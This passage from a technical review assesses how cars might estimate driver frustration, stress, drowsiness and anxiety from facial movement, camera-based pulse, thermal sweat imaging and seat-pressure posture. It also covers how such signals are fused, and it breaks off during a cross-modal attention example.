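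Talking moves the mouth in ways that overlap with the signs of frustration. People press their lips together to say *b*, *m* and *p*, and pucker them to say *oo*. Abdić, Fridman and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Driver Frustration Detection from Audio and Video in the Wild*, a study of 20 drivers using a voice-controlled navigation system. They analysed the driver's face only while the system was speaking, and the driver's voice only while the driver was speaking. The method suits conversations in which the car can track whose turn it is. It would be harder to apply to a driver chatting with a passenger or talking on the phone.

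Singing is probably harder to filter out than a sneeze, because software can ignore brief expressions but a song goes on for minutes. A singer opens her mouth wide, stretches her lips and may raise her brows on a high note, and Zhang and colleagues measured these same movements after the crash. A microphone could detect when the driver is making noise, so that the software gives less weight to her mouth. That would leave mainly her eyes and brows, but the clearest signs of frustration in the simulator were around the mouth.

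## Stress and arousal from facial movement, sweat and pulse

Drivers can control their facial expressions much more easily than their pulse or sweating. Researchers therefore try to estimate stress from changes in pulse and sweating as well as from facial movement, and cameras can measure some of these changes without touching the driver.

### How the body responds to a demand

If a lorry drifts towards a driver's lane as she overtakes it, her brain activates the sympathetic nervous system, a network of nerves that prepares the body for action. The parasympathetic system conserves energy and predominates in states such as relief and contentment, according to *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*. Both systems are always active, and stress shifts the balance between them.

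Within a few seconds of a stressful event, a driver's heart speeds up and her breathing quickens. The intervals between heartbeats usually become more even, so her heart rate variability falls. Her palms and the skin around her nose sweat, and the damp skin conducts electricity better. Small blood vessels in the skin narrow, which slowly cools the tip of her nose.

Some of these signals also drift for reasons unrelated to stress. Skin under an electrode gradually absorbs moisture, which changes its conductance, and skin temperature depends on the surrounding air (Avramidis, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring*).

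### One reaction with many causes

A faster pulse could mean that a driver is angry, happy or too hot. In *Multilevel analysis of facial expressions of emotion and script*, heart rate was higher for anger, fear, surprise and happiness than for sadness or disgust. Skin conductance was higher for anger, fear and surprise than for happiness. Combining the two signals might therefore help a little in telling happiness from the other three, but it wouldn't separate anger from fear.

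Researchers disagree about whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites a review of 134 studies in which anger usually raised heart rate and lowered heart rate variability. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* cites a later meta-analysis that could not confirm distinct patterns for different emotions. Both findings can be true, because anger may reliably cause these changes even if other emotions cause them too. To detect anger, a car needs a pattern that is both reliable and specific to anger.

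### Measuring a pulse from video

Remote photoplethysmography measures the pulse from a video of the skin. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs light, so the skin reflects slightly less light just after each beat. The change is usually well under 1 percent. If a patch of cheek has a brightness of 140 on a camera's scale of 0 to 255, a change of 0.3 percent is less than half a step on that scale. Detecting such a small change reliably requires averaging over thousands of pixels.

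*Optimize-at-Capture* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical processing sequence. Software finds the face, divides the skin into patches, and averages the red, green and blue values of each patch in every frame. It then cuts these three signals into short overlapping windows and expresses each value relative to the window's average.

The next step removes as much of the effect of movement and changing light as possible. When a shadow crosses a face, the red, green and blue values tend to fall by similar proportions, whereas a heartbeat affects green more than red. Suppose a shadow dims every colour by 5 percent, while a heartbeat dims green by a further 0.5 percent and red by a further 0.1 percent. Subtracting the red signal from the green one cancels the shadow and leaves a pulse signal of 0.4 percent. Established methods combine all three colours in more elaborate ways but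 rely on the same difference.

A filter then keeps only rhythms that could be a heartbeat, here 0.6 to 3 cycles a second, or 36 to 180 beats a minute. The software averages the patches with the clearest signals and looks for the strongest remaining rhythm. If that is 1.2 cycles a second, the pulse is 72 beats a minute. Precision depends on the length of the window. In a 10-second window, the software can separate two rhythms only if they differ by about 6 beats a minute. A 30-second window reduces that to 2 beats but blurs a reaction that lasts five seconds.

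The near-infrared cameras in most driver monitoring systems make pulse harder to measure. They normally record one brightness value per pixel instead of three colours, so the software can't cancel a shadow by subtracting one colour from another. Blood also absorbs near-infrared light less strongly than green light, which weakens the pulse signal. But the camera's own lamps provide steadier light than the sun.

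### Pulse errors in moving cars

The software looks for a rhythm, so other rhythms can be mistaken for the pulse. If a car passes trees 10 metres apart at 50 km/h, sunlight flickers across the driver's face about 83 times a minute, which is a plausible pulse. Vibration from a rough road or nodding to music can also produce a false peak. Nešković and Miljković (2026), in *A Signal Extraction Approach for Remote Heart Rate Variability Assessment*, warn that such movements can give a signal one strong, regular rhythm, which makes it score well on a standard quality measure.

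Head turns bring different skin into view and change how the light falls on it. Choi and Lee (2026), in *MS-rPPG*, compared several neural networks on recordings of 18 people in the passenger seat of a car. One network's average error rose from 5.4 beats a minute with small head movements to 34.8 with large ones. Their own network, which combined colour and near-infrared video, had an error of 4.3 in both conditions. Its error rose to between 9.6 and 11.8 when they tested it on a separate group of 50 people who were driving.

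Exposure is another source of error. An ordinary camera sets its exposure for the whole picture, so dark seats and a dark roof can make it overexpose the face. A pixel at the maximum value of 255 can't register a pulse, and later processing can't recover it. Wang, Cai and colleagues therefore took a short and a long exposure in quick succession and calculated the next frame's exposure from them. For example, if 5 milliseconds gives a brightness of 70 and 16 milliseconds gives 180, each extra millisecond adds 10, so 12 milliseconds will reach their target of 140.

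In a test on real roads with 48 drivers, 57 percent of the method's readings were within 5 beats a minute of the true pulse, compared with 25 percent using the camera's automatic exposure. In heavy rain at dusk the method did worse than automatic exposure, because taking three frames in quick succession left too little time to expose each one.

*PhysDrive* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared cameras and radar on another 48 drivers, testing each method on people who were not in its training data. The table gives average errors from all four studies.

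| Study | Conditions | Method | Error, beats a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nešković and Miljković | Simulator, steady light | Colour, best settings | 1.9 |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Real roads | Colour, best network | 6.3 |
| | | Colour, classical methods | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| | | Near-infrared, best network | 10.7 |
| | | Radar | 3.7 |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues | Real roads | Colour, automatic exposure | 14.1 |
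| | | Colour, adjusted exposure | 7.8 |
| Choi and Lee | Real driving, new people | Colour and near-infrared | 9.6 to 11.8 |

The simulator figure is optimistic because Nešković and Miljković relied on a simultaneous heart recording, which would not be available in a car. They used the recording to set their filter and to choose the region of the face that best matched it.

The near-infrared result is the most relevant to production cars, but the readings barely followed the true pulse, with a correlation of only 0.12. The best colour network reached 0.61. Radar, which detects the small movements of the chest, reached 0.97, but it needs an extra device and was less accurate on bumpy roads.

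If an argument on the phone raises a driver's pulse by eight beats a minute, a system with an average error of six beats will often miss the rise or report one that hasn't happened. Comparing two readings from the same driver would remove a constant error, but not errors caused by light and movement, which change from minute to minute.

Heart rate variability is even harder to measure, because the software has to time individual beats. One common measure is based on how much each interval between beats differs from the next. Healthy adults at rest typically score around 40 milliseconds, but Nešković and Miljković's lowest average error was 81 milliseconds, even in steady light. They report that the camera reproduced the overall pattern of differences between resting and simulated driving, so the method may be more useful for comparing groups in research than for judging one driver.

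### Sweat and temperature around the nose

A thermal camera records the heat that skin emits, which an ordinary driver-facing camera can't detect. The wavelengths are roughly ten times longer than those of a driver monitoring system's lamps. Evaporating sweat cools the skin, so active pores appear as small dark spots in a thermal image.

Pavlidis, Dcosta and colleagues (2016), in *Dissecting Driver Behaviors Under Cognitive, Emotional, Sensorimotor, and Mixed Stressors*, used these spots to measure drivers' arousal in a driving simulator in Texas. An operator marked the area between the nose and the upper lip in the first frame, and software followed it as the head moved. Another program calculated how strongly cold spots speckled the area.

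The 59 people in the analysis were either 18 to 27 years old or over 60. Each drove the same stretch of simulated highway four times, in random order: once with no extra task, once while answering mathematical and analytical questions, once while answering emotionally stirring questions, and once while sending text messages. All three tasks increased sweating compared with the same person's drive without a task, and made the steering more erratic.

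These results are good evidence that the measure responds to arousal, but it can't distinguish between the three causes. It also failed on nine men with facial hair, 13 percent of those with otherwise complete data. The camera cost nearly $5,000.

Nose temperature is a simpler thermal measure. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* describes a study in which drivers' noses cooled during mental arithmetic, both in a simulator and on the road, but their foreheads stayed at a steady temperature. Comparing the two helps correct for cabin temperature, though a dashboard vent aimed at the nose could still distort the reading.

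The study was about mental workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. Workload and stress often rise together, but a driver can concentrate hard on a complicated junction without feeling stressed. A cooler nose doesn't distinguish workload from stress.

### The idea of a best level of arousal

In the Texas simulator, higher arousal didn't always mean worse lane keeping. Drivers drifted further from the centre of the lane when they texted, but they often drifted less when answering questions than when they had no task, even though they sweated more and steered more erratically.

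This result fits poorly with the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that people perform best at a medium level of arousal and worse when they are drowsy or highly stressed. Textbooks usually draw it as an upside-down U. The law is based on narrower experiments that the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908. They gave mice electric shocks as the mice learned to tell a light box from a dark one. Stronger shocks sped up learning when the difference in brightness was obvious, but moderate shocks worked best when it was subtle.

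*The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* explains that later psychologists, notably Donald Hebb in the 1950s, dropped the result for easy tasks and kept only the single curve. *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models* makes the same criticism. *From law to folklore* examined how managers apply the law to stress at work and found no empirical basis for it.

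More favourable evidence comes from the University of Amsterdam (2024), whose researchers tracked arousal by pupil size and found that people made decisions about sights and sounds best when arousal was moderate. The university describes past results as mixed. Its own study used brief laboratory tasks, and the changes in arousal were much milder than real fear.

The lower half of the curve has strong support for driving, since drowsy people drive badly. The upper half is less certain. Pavlidis and colleagues expect that extreme stress would make driving unsafe, but they couldn't ethically test it, and they acknowledge that practice may have affected their results. Lane keeping is also only one part of safe driving, because a driver doing sums may hold her lane well but brake late. None of these experiments establishes what level of arousal a car should aim for in its driver.

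### Facial movement in texting drivers

Taamneh, Tsiamyrtzis and colleagues (2017), in *A multimodal dataset for various forms of distracted driving*, published the recordings from the Texas experiment, including videos of the drivers' faces. Valergaki and colleagues used these recordings to test whether facial movement could reveal stress. They compared the baseline drive, which had no extra task, with the texting drive on the same road.

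| Phase of the texting drive | Approximate length | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 seconds | Driving only |
| 2 | 160 seconds | Texting |
| 3 | 240 seconds | Driving only, with a detour |
| 4 | 160 seconds | Texting |
| 5 | 120 seconds | Driving only |

In the two texting phases, the driver received words on a phone one at a time and typed each one back. Valergaki and colleagues treated both phases as stress.

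The researchers described each frame with 56 numbers from a 3D face model. After smoothing out jitter, they calculated each number's average rate of change during a phase, then subtracted the same driver's rate in the same phase of the baseline drive. If texting had no effect, these differences should average about zero across the drivers. For 38 of the 56 numbers, the average differed significantly from zero in both texting phases. With the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant differences in any one phase.

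How many of the 56 numbers changed depends on the processing. Without smoothing, the count is all 56 in the paper's text but 37 in a figure caption. The more robust finding is that texting affected how quickly the face and head moved more than their average position.

Valergaki and colleagues then trained a neural network to classify nine-second windows of driving. They labeled a window as stress if more than 40 percent of its frames came from a texting phase. They divided the drivers into five groups, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. No driver's recordings were in both the training and the test data.

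| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Face alone | 84.1% | 0.91 |
| Pulse, breathing and sweat around the nose | 51.0% | 0.53 |
| Face and bodily signals together | 86.6% | 0.92 |

AUROC is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen stress window higher than a randomly chosen calm one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding bodily signals improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, a small gain given that accuracy with both inputs varied by about 5 points between test groups. A simpler way of combining the inputs gave 83.1 percent accuracy, slightly worse than the face alone.

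The 84.1 percent is much more credible because the network was tested on new people rather than on drivers in the training data. But the network also used each test driver's baseline drive to measure how far her movements departed from normal. A car would need a similar record of its driver when she was calm, on a comparable road, to work the same way.

### Texting, arithmetic and stress in traffic

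The main doubt about this result is whether the network detected stress or only the movements that go with texting. Texting drivers keep lowering their heads to look at the phone and raising them to look at the road, and head rotation was among the features most strongly linked to the stress label, along with movements of the mouth and jaw. The network might therefore label a relaxed driver texting at a red light as stressed, and miss the stress of a frightened driver who keeps her head still while boxed in by lorries.

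The poor result for bodily signals strengthens this doubt. The drivers' pulse, breathing and sweating, averaged over whole phases, all changed significantly while they texted. But nine seconds contains only about ten heartbeats and two or three breaths, and resting pulses differ widely between people, so the network had little chance of detecting a slow change in arousal in that time. It could more easily have detected a glance down at a phone, which takes only a second or two.

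Mental arithmetic avoids the glances, though answering aloud moves the mouth and disturbs breathing. It does put people under strain. After each drive in Texas, the drivers filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six ratings that include mental demand, effort and frustration. All six ratings were higher for the drive with mathematical and analytical questions than for the drive without a task. The emotional questions raised only three ratings, and frustration wasn't one of them.

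Even so, arithmetic questions are a better model of mental workload than of stress in traffic. A wrong answer has no serious consequences, and the driver knows the questions will soon stop. In traffic, someone following too closely could injure her, and she can't make them back off.

Avramidis and colleagues tested conditions closer to real traffic by staging frustrating and alarming events in a simulator, such as getting stuck behind a delivery van, driving through fog and seeing a crash. The 31 participants wore contact sensors. Software trained on the sensor data distinguished the stressful part of the session from the calm driving before it with an AUROC of 0.77. But it was better at distinguishing the calm recovery period at the end from that early driving, with an AUROC of 0.80. It had largely learned to detect slow changes over the session, such as drifting skin temperature.

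The researchers corrected for this by comparing the period shortly after each event with other moments in the same stressful part of the drive. The AUROC fell to 0.66, which is above chance but too low for a reliable judgement about one driver. The software responded most clearly to the delivery van (0.79) and the crash (0.74), but showed no clear response to fog or sudden braking. Reactions also faded with repetition, and the second set of roadworks produced a weaker response than the first in 12 of 14 sessions. Even good contact sensors were poor at detecting several common driving stressors, and a camera would probably do worse.

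### Choosing a reference measure for stress

Researchers have no widely agreed scale for drivers' stress comparable to the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. Valergaki et al. and Avramidis et al. both labelled periods by what happened to the drivers, not by how stressed they felt. This gives precise timings but ignores differences in how drivers react. A questionnaire records how the driver felt, but a single rating after a drive of 12 or 13 minutes can't show when the feeling began or ended.

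Bodily signals can be measured continuously, but they may not match what the driver feels. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) report in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* that earlier experiments found little agreement between people's emotional experience and their bodily responses. A camera system could therefore track a driver's sweating accurately and still produce a stress estimate that differs from her own account.

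Driving performance is another possible reference. In the study by Avramidis and colleagues, larger bodily responses correlated with larger changes in steering variability (0.42) among the 16 people with enough events to analyse. However, the Texas drives with questions showed that more variable steering isn't necessarily more dangerous.

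## Posture and upper-body movement

When sunglasses or a turned head hide a driver's eyes, a camera can often still capture her shoulders, and seat sensors can measure her posture without a camera. Inferring her psychological state from her posture is harder, because people also shift when they are uncomfortable or reaching for something.

### Cameras, depth cameras and seat mats

Software can use the joint positions that a neural network locates in a camera image to calculate how far the head has dropped towards the shoulders, whether one shoulder is lower than the other, and how much the body moves each minute. A forward lean is harder to measure this way, because if a driver slumps 5 cm towards a camera 80 cm away, her shoulders look only about 7 percent wider. A depth camera measures the distance to each visible point, so it can detect those 5 cm directly.

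A pressure mat is a thin sheet containing a grid of sensors, and researchers usually put one on the seat cushion and another on the backrest. The software calculates the area of contact, the share of the load on each region, and the centre of pressure, which is the average sensor position weighted by pressure:

centre of pressure = Σ *pᵢxᵢ* / Σ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the pressure on a sensor and *xᵢ* is its position. Suppose 70 percent of the load on the cushion is centred 10 cm from the backrest and 30 percent is centred 30 cm from it. The centre of pressure is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30, or 16 cm from the backrest. If the driver leans forward and the split becomes 60 to 40, the centre of pressure moves to 18 cm.

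| Measure | Ordinary camera | Depth camera | Seat mats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head drop | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trunk lean | Sideways well, forwards poorly | Yes | Yes |
| Shoulder height | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fidgeting or stillness | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the trunk and legs |
| Hand position | If the hands are in view | If the hands are in view | No |

Zhao, Beurier and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Driver Posture Monitoring Using Pressure Sensors with Lower Resolution*, tested what mats can recognise. In a stationary mock-up of a car, 23 people performed 42 tasks, such as braking, drinking coffee and reading a book. The researchers scored the software with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

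F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

On people it had not trained on, the software averaged an F1 score of 0.91 for five trunk postures but only 0.70 for a right foot on the brake. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so a precision of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5 give 0.64. The two mats, each with 1,848 sensors, cost more than €10,000. With 145 sensors per mat, the average score for all postures fell only from 0.86 to 0.85. With 13 per mat, the score for one trunk posture, which differed from another mainly in its sideways tilt, fell from 0.85 to 0.05.

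### From posture to state

Muscle tone, the slight, constant tension that holds up the head and trunk, falls as sleep approaches, so a drowsy driver may slump without noticing. But much of this drop may come only after sleep has begun, which would make slumping, like nodding, a late sign. Tense drivers may brace themselves against the seat or grip the wheel hard. The evidence for these links varies.

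| Proposed link | Evidence from drivers |
|---|---|
| Drowsy drivers slump as their muscles slacken | Indirect: posture improved drowsiness estimates in a simulator |
| Drowsy drivers fidget to stay awake, then go still | Researchers' descriptions of drivers |
| Drowsy drivers shift their weight in simpler patterns | A simulator experiment after a night without sleep |
| Anxious drivers press harder into the seat and sway more | A simulator experiment, measured mainly before driving |
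| Tense drivers grip the wheel hard | Assumed here; the anxiety experiment did not measure grip |

When they label their data, some researchers assume that posture or movement indicates drowsiness. *Effects of a Motion Seat System on Driver's Passive Task-Related Fatigue*, an on-road study, includes a tilting or shaking head and scratching in its criteria for a drowsy driver. *Early Drowsiness Detection via Second-Order Derivative Analysis of Heart Rate Variability* (Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives posture 15 percent of the weight in a drowsiness score based on video. Neither measure can test the assumption, because the researchers used it to define drowsiness.

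### Adding seat posture to blinks

A group based mainly at Panasonic carried out a more direct test and published a drowsiness model in 2020. *Comprehensive Driver Drowsiness Level Detection Model Combining Multimodal Information* (Sunagawa, Shikii and colleagues, 2021) describes how the group built it. After a good night's sleep, 49 people followed a car around a monotonous simulated motorway for about an hour in mid-afternoon. A camera recorded their blinks and head position, and a pressure sensor in the seat recorded shifts in their weight.

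Two trained raters watched each face video and scored drowsiness from 1 to 5 every five seconds. The researchers averaged these scores over three minutes to get the reference measure. They tested the model on people it had not trained on, using equal amounts of data from each drowsiness level. The table gives the model's F1 scores.

| Drowsiness level | Blinks only | Blinks and posture |
|---|---|---|
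| 1: not at all sleepy | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 2: slightly sleepy | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3: sleepy | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 4: quite sleepy | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 5: very sleepy | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Sunagawa and colleagues emphasise the improvement for weak drowsiness, where the average score for levels 1 to 3 rose from 0.36 to 0.52. About two-thirds of that gain came from level 1, in which the driver isn't sleepy at all. Posture therefore helped more in recognising alert drivers, which could prevent unnecessary warnings, than in detecting the first signs of sleepiness. Posture alone scored only 0.24, compared with about 0.20 for random guessing among five equally common levels.

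The reference measure may also have favoured posture. The raters could see each driver's head, and the researchers suspect that the raters unconsciously responded to slack neck muscles and slight tilts. The model's posture data included head position from the same camera. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to judge drivers as the raters did, rather than getting better at detecting sleepiness.

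The researchers left tests in real cars for later work. They expect a moving car to add brief disturbances from vibration, braking and acceleration, and propose to remove these by analysing slow changes in posture. This approach seems plausible for a slump that develops over half an hour, but it would make a sudden collapse harder to detect.

### Simpler movements after a night without sleep

The pattern of a driver's movements may be more informative than their size. In *Assessment of Driver's Drowsiness Based on Fractal Dimensional Analysis* (Murata, Kita and Karwowski, 2018), 19 male students stayed awake all night, then drove a simulator for up to an hour starting at six in the morning. They also drove for 20 minutes on another day after normal sleep. Mats on the seat and backrest recorded the centre of pressure five times a second.

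The researchers couldn't easily distinguish the two states from the size of the movements, so they calculated the fractal dimension, a measure of how complex the pattern is. Their method treats each short run of successive movements as a point in space and counts the share of pairs of points, *C*, that lie within a distance *r* of each other. Over a suitable range, this share follows

*C*(*r*) ∝ *r*ᵛ

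where *v* estimates the dimension. If the points lie along a line, doubling *r* roughly doubles the share of close pairs, so *v* is about 1. If they fill a flat surface, doubling *r* roughly quadruples the share and *v* is about 2. More varied movements spread the points more widely and give a higher value.

The dimension was lower after the sleepless night for all 19 students. It also fell between the start and end of the sleep-deprived drive, including in the four students who never met the researchers' criterion for a virtual crash. The results are consistent, but they come from young men after extreme sleep loss. A student who is dozing off also steers less, which could make his weight shifts simpler even if his posture control hasn't changed. The calculation needed at least 200 seconds of data, which is too long to detect a microsleep.

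Murata and colleagues call a lower dimension a necessary and sufficient condition for reduced arousal. That goes too far, because they didn't test whether discomfort, boredom or a quiet road could also lower the dimension. An earlier simulator study from the same university, *Exploration of Possibility of Driver's Drowsiness Prediction with High Accuracy* (Murata, Naitoh and colleagues), tried to predict drivers' own drowsiness ratings from measures including neck angle, foot pressure and how often they moved.

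There is little other work on seat pressure and fatigue. *Analysis of Physiological Parameters and Driver Posture for Prevention of Road Accidents* (Babur, Moukadem and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment with four people, in which the researchers simply assumed that participants were more tired in the evening than in the morning. In another, software detected fatigue with over 92 percent accuracy, but the dataset was small and the labels came from participants' own ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale.

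### Anxious drivers

Anxiety seems to change how people's weight presses on a seat. In *Driver Anxiety Detection Based on Seated Pressure Characteristics*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people aged 19 to 30. To make the participants anxious, the researchers had them count backwards from 1,000 in threes and told them it was an intelligence test. They used landscape videos to calm them. The participants' own ratings confirmed that the two conditions felt different.

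In the 25 people analysed, pressure and contact area under the thighs and buttocks and behind the lower back were about 10 to 20 percent higher during anxiety. The centre of pressure also swayed more from front to back, but not from side to side. Of 108 pressure statistics, 40 differed significantly, at a threshold strict enough that chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference on average. Body weight doesn't change with mood, so the extra load probably came from people bracing against the seat or taking weight off their feet.

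However, the calm condition always came first. Pressure on a seat tends to rise as people settle into it, so some of the difference may reflect time spent sitting. People pressed a buzzer when they felt anxious, and the researchers analysed the five seconds before and after that moment. Reaching for the buzzer could also have shifted their weight.

The participants then drove the same simulated route twice, once calm, with soothing music, and once anxious, with unsettling music. For each traffic situation, the researchers subtracted the calm pressure pattern from the anxious one and compared the result with the same difference measured before driving. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same pattern of change and 0 means no relation, entering a roundabout scored 0.70, heavy traffic 0.60 and parking 0.30. The subtraction cancels the effects of driving only if people brake and steer the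 same way in both drives, but anxious people may brake harder. The experiment also didn't test whether software could recognise anxiety in a new driver.

Tension may not appear in posture at all, and a driver sitting still may be calm, tense or nearly asleep. Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* that a driver can be under high demand without any distinctive posture or hand movement.

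### Acted states in simulated train drivers

Train drivers do not steer, so software can't use steering to judge their alertness. They reach for levers and turn to check side panels, so their upper-body movements are more informative than those of most car drivers. *Graph-Based Recognition of Simulated Train-Driver States From Facial and Upper-Body Keypoints* (Nocentini, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) compared face and body measurements from 25 students and researchers sitting at a desk.

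Each person made nine videos of two and a half minutes each, one for every combination of three states and three lighting settings. For the alert state, they watched a film of a railway track and followed instructions to move levers, press buttons and check panels. For the "not alert" state, they closed their eyes and pretended to sleep. For the emergency state, they pretended to faint, clutched their chests or held their heads. The room lights were on, off, or switching on and off every 15 seconds to imitate tunnels.

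An ordinary colour camera recorded the videos. The researchers trained neural networks on 15 people, used five more to tune them, and tested them on the remaining five. The table gives the accuracy for the three states; guessing would score about 33 percent.

| Lighting | Face only | Body only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 78% | 64% | 81% |
| Off | 76% | 55% | 75% |
| Switching | 72% | 63% | 77% |
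| All settings | 75% | 61% | 78% |

Adding body data to face data raised the score by 3 points with the lights on and 5 with switching lights, but in the dark the face alone did slightly better. None of these differences is reliable, because each lighting setting had only 15 test videos and a single video accounts for almost 7 points. The body-only version also included rough positions for the eyes, ears and mouth, so the contribution of the trunk and arms alone is unknown.

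The network using both inputs recognised 54 percent of the emergency samples and labelled another 34 percent "not alert". Nocentini and colleagues attribute this confusion to people slumping forward or tilting their heads back in both states. When they removed the emergency state, accuracy reached 99 percent with the lights on. The two remaining states were easy to tell apart, because the videos showed people either with closed eyes or busy with levers. The result therefore gives little idea of how the network would judge a sleepy driver whose eyes are open.

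When the researchers masked one body point at a time in the network's input, the right wrist mattered most, followed by the shoulders. The instructions to participants could explain this, since alert people used their hands on the controls and people acting an emergency put their hands to their heads or chests. The network might therefore classify a real train driver who is resting her hands between signals as less alert than she is.

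### Other reasons for a change in posture

Discomfort is the most obvious alternative explanation for fidgeting, and like drowsiness it grows during a long drive. Lantoine, Lecocq and colleagues (2021), in *Car seat impact on driver's sitting behavior and perceived discomfort*, had 21 people drive a 195 km route on real roads in each of three seats. Discomfort had risen significantly by 23 minutes in all three. They cite earlier research linking frequent shifts of position to growing discomfort. They also found significantly more shifts on the firm seat than on the two soft ones, although they write in their discussion that the seat had no effect.

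The researchers excluded anyone who had had back pain in the previous year, but in everyday traffic a driver with a sore back may lean to one side or shift repeatedly while fully alert. They also gave everyone the same sports outfit, partly because seams can leave marks on a pressure map. A wallet in a driver's back pocket would probably affect the map more than a seam does.

Two people who sit the same way can produce different pressure patterns because of their body size and seat adjustment. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each person's posture with their own standard driving posture, and they found no clear relationship between body mass index and accuracy. In a car, the software would need to record each driver's normal posture and update it whenever the driver adjusts the seat. If the driver is already slumping from tiredness at either point, the software will treat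 the slump as normal.

A seat belt can hide part of the driver's shoulder from the camera and hold the trunk back when the driver slumps. Reaching for a bottle may look like a slump for a second or two, but the driver usually sits up again. Software can therefore wait before classifying the movement as a slump, although this delay is harder to accept if the driver has fainted.

Posture can also disrupt other sensors. Vaussenat and colleagues measured heartbeats through electrodes in the backrest and found that the signal worsened when people leaned forward. Synthetic clothing and a small build can also weaken it. The electrodes may therefore lose the heartbeat of a driver who slumps away from the backrest, just when her posture suggests something is wrong.

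A moving car subjects the driver to forces that a stationary simulator does not. In a bend with a sideways acceleration of 0.2 g, a 40 kg upper body pushes sideways with a force equal to the weight of about 8 kg. This may shift the centre of pressure more than a change in the driver's state would. *On-Road Evaluation of an Unobtrusive In-Vehicle Pressure-Based Driver Respiration Monitoring System* (2025) describes a pilot study that measured breathing with a fluid-filled bladder in the driver's seat. Breathing is regular, but the researchers still had to filter out substantial background noise and movement.

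Vibration can also look like slow swaying in a seat sensor's readings. Seated drivers resonate at about 4 to 8 cycles a second, according to Lantoine and colleagues, but the seat sensors in the drowsiness and anxiety experiments took only five readings a second. At that rate, a vibration of 4.9 cycles a second produces the same readings as a sway of one cycle every ten seconds. Averaging the readings afterwards would not reliably separate the two, so a seat sensor for road use needs to sample faster or filter out the vibration before each reading.

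## Combining the signals into one estimate

Measurements of a driver's eyelids, expression, pulse, posture and steering become unreliable under different conditions, so combining them can give a better estimate than any one alone. Before combining them, software has to turn 30 measurements a second into values that change as slowly as the driver's state.

### Windows, smoothing and delay

One frame with closed eyes usually means a blink, so software summarises a window of many frames and slides the window forward as the drive continues. *Driver drowsiness estimation using EEG signals* (2022) calculated PERCLOS over one minute and moved the window by 30 seconds. In *Driver Drowsiness Classification Based on Eye Blink and Head Movement Features* (2020), Dreißig, Baccour and colleagues averaged their measurements over ten minutes and moved the window by one minute.

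Smoothing removes brief jumps from a signal. *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, a simulator study, applied two filters to the eye aspect ratio. A median filter replaced each value with the middle value of 17 neighbouring frames, and a moving average then took the mean of five. At 30 frames a second, the median filter erases any eye closure of eight frames or fewer, about a quarter of a second. This removes many ordinary blinks and keeps long closures, so the filter is suitable for drowsiness warnings but not for counting blinks.

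Averaging over a longer window makes the estimate steadier but slower to react. If the share of time a driver's eyes are closed jumps from 5 to 25 percent and the system's limit is 15 percent, the average reaches the limit only when the higher rate has filled half the window.

| Window | Delay | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 150 metres |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 0.9 km |
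| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 9.2 km |

If the system updates its estimate only once a minute, the delay can be up to a minute longer. Researchers who analyse a finished recording can avoid much of the delay by centring the window on the moment of interest, but a car can't use frames it hasn't recorded yet.

Many systems therefore run a slow rule and a fast one together. In the 2026 simulator study, a driver counted as drowsy if PERCLOS reached 30 percent or the eyes stayed closed for two seconds. *Multi-Index Driver Drowsiness Detection Method Based on Driver's Facial Recognition* gives an example with thresholds of 20 percent and three seconds.

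### Early fusion, late fusion and attention

Suppose a driver is squinting into low sun. Software that analyses her eyelids estimates a 0.80 probability that she is drowsy, while software that analyses her steering estimates 0.20.

Late fusion makes a separate estimate from each signal and then combines the estimates. *Data Fusion to Develop a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* multiplies each estimate by a weight based on how accurate that method has been. If the eyelid estimate is 0.80 with a weight of 0.7, and the steering estimate is 0.20 with a weight of 0.3, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.62. When a signal disappears, the software can drop it and rescale the other weights. But a fixed weight gives the eyelid estimate as much influence in glare as in good light.

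Early fusion combines the measurements first, and one network then makes an estimate from all of them. The network can learn that narrowed eyes with normal steering usually mean squinting, and so give a low probability of drowsiness, but only if its training recordings include that combination. The signals also have to line up in time, which is awkward when a camera delivers 30 values a second and a heart monitor about one.

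Cross-modal attention lets the network change the weights from moment to moment. The network calculates how relevant each part of one signal is to the other, and turns these relevance scores into weights that add up to 1. If glare leads it to score the eyelids 0.5 and the steering 2.0, the weights are:

eyelids: exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(2.0)) = 0.18

steering: exp(2.0) / (exp(0.5) + exp(2.0)) = 0.82

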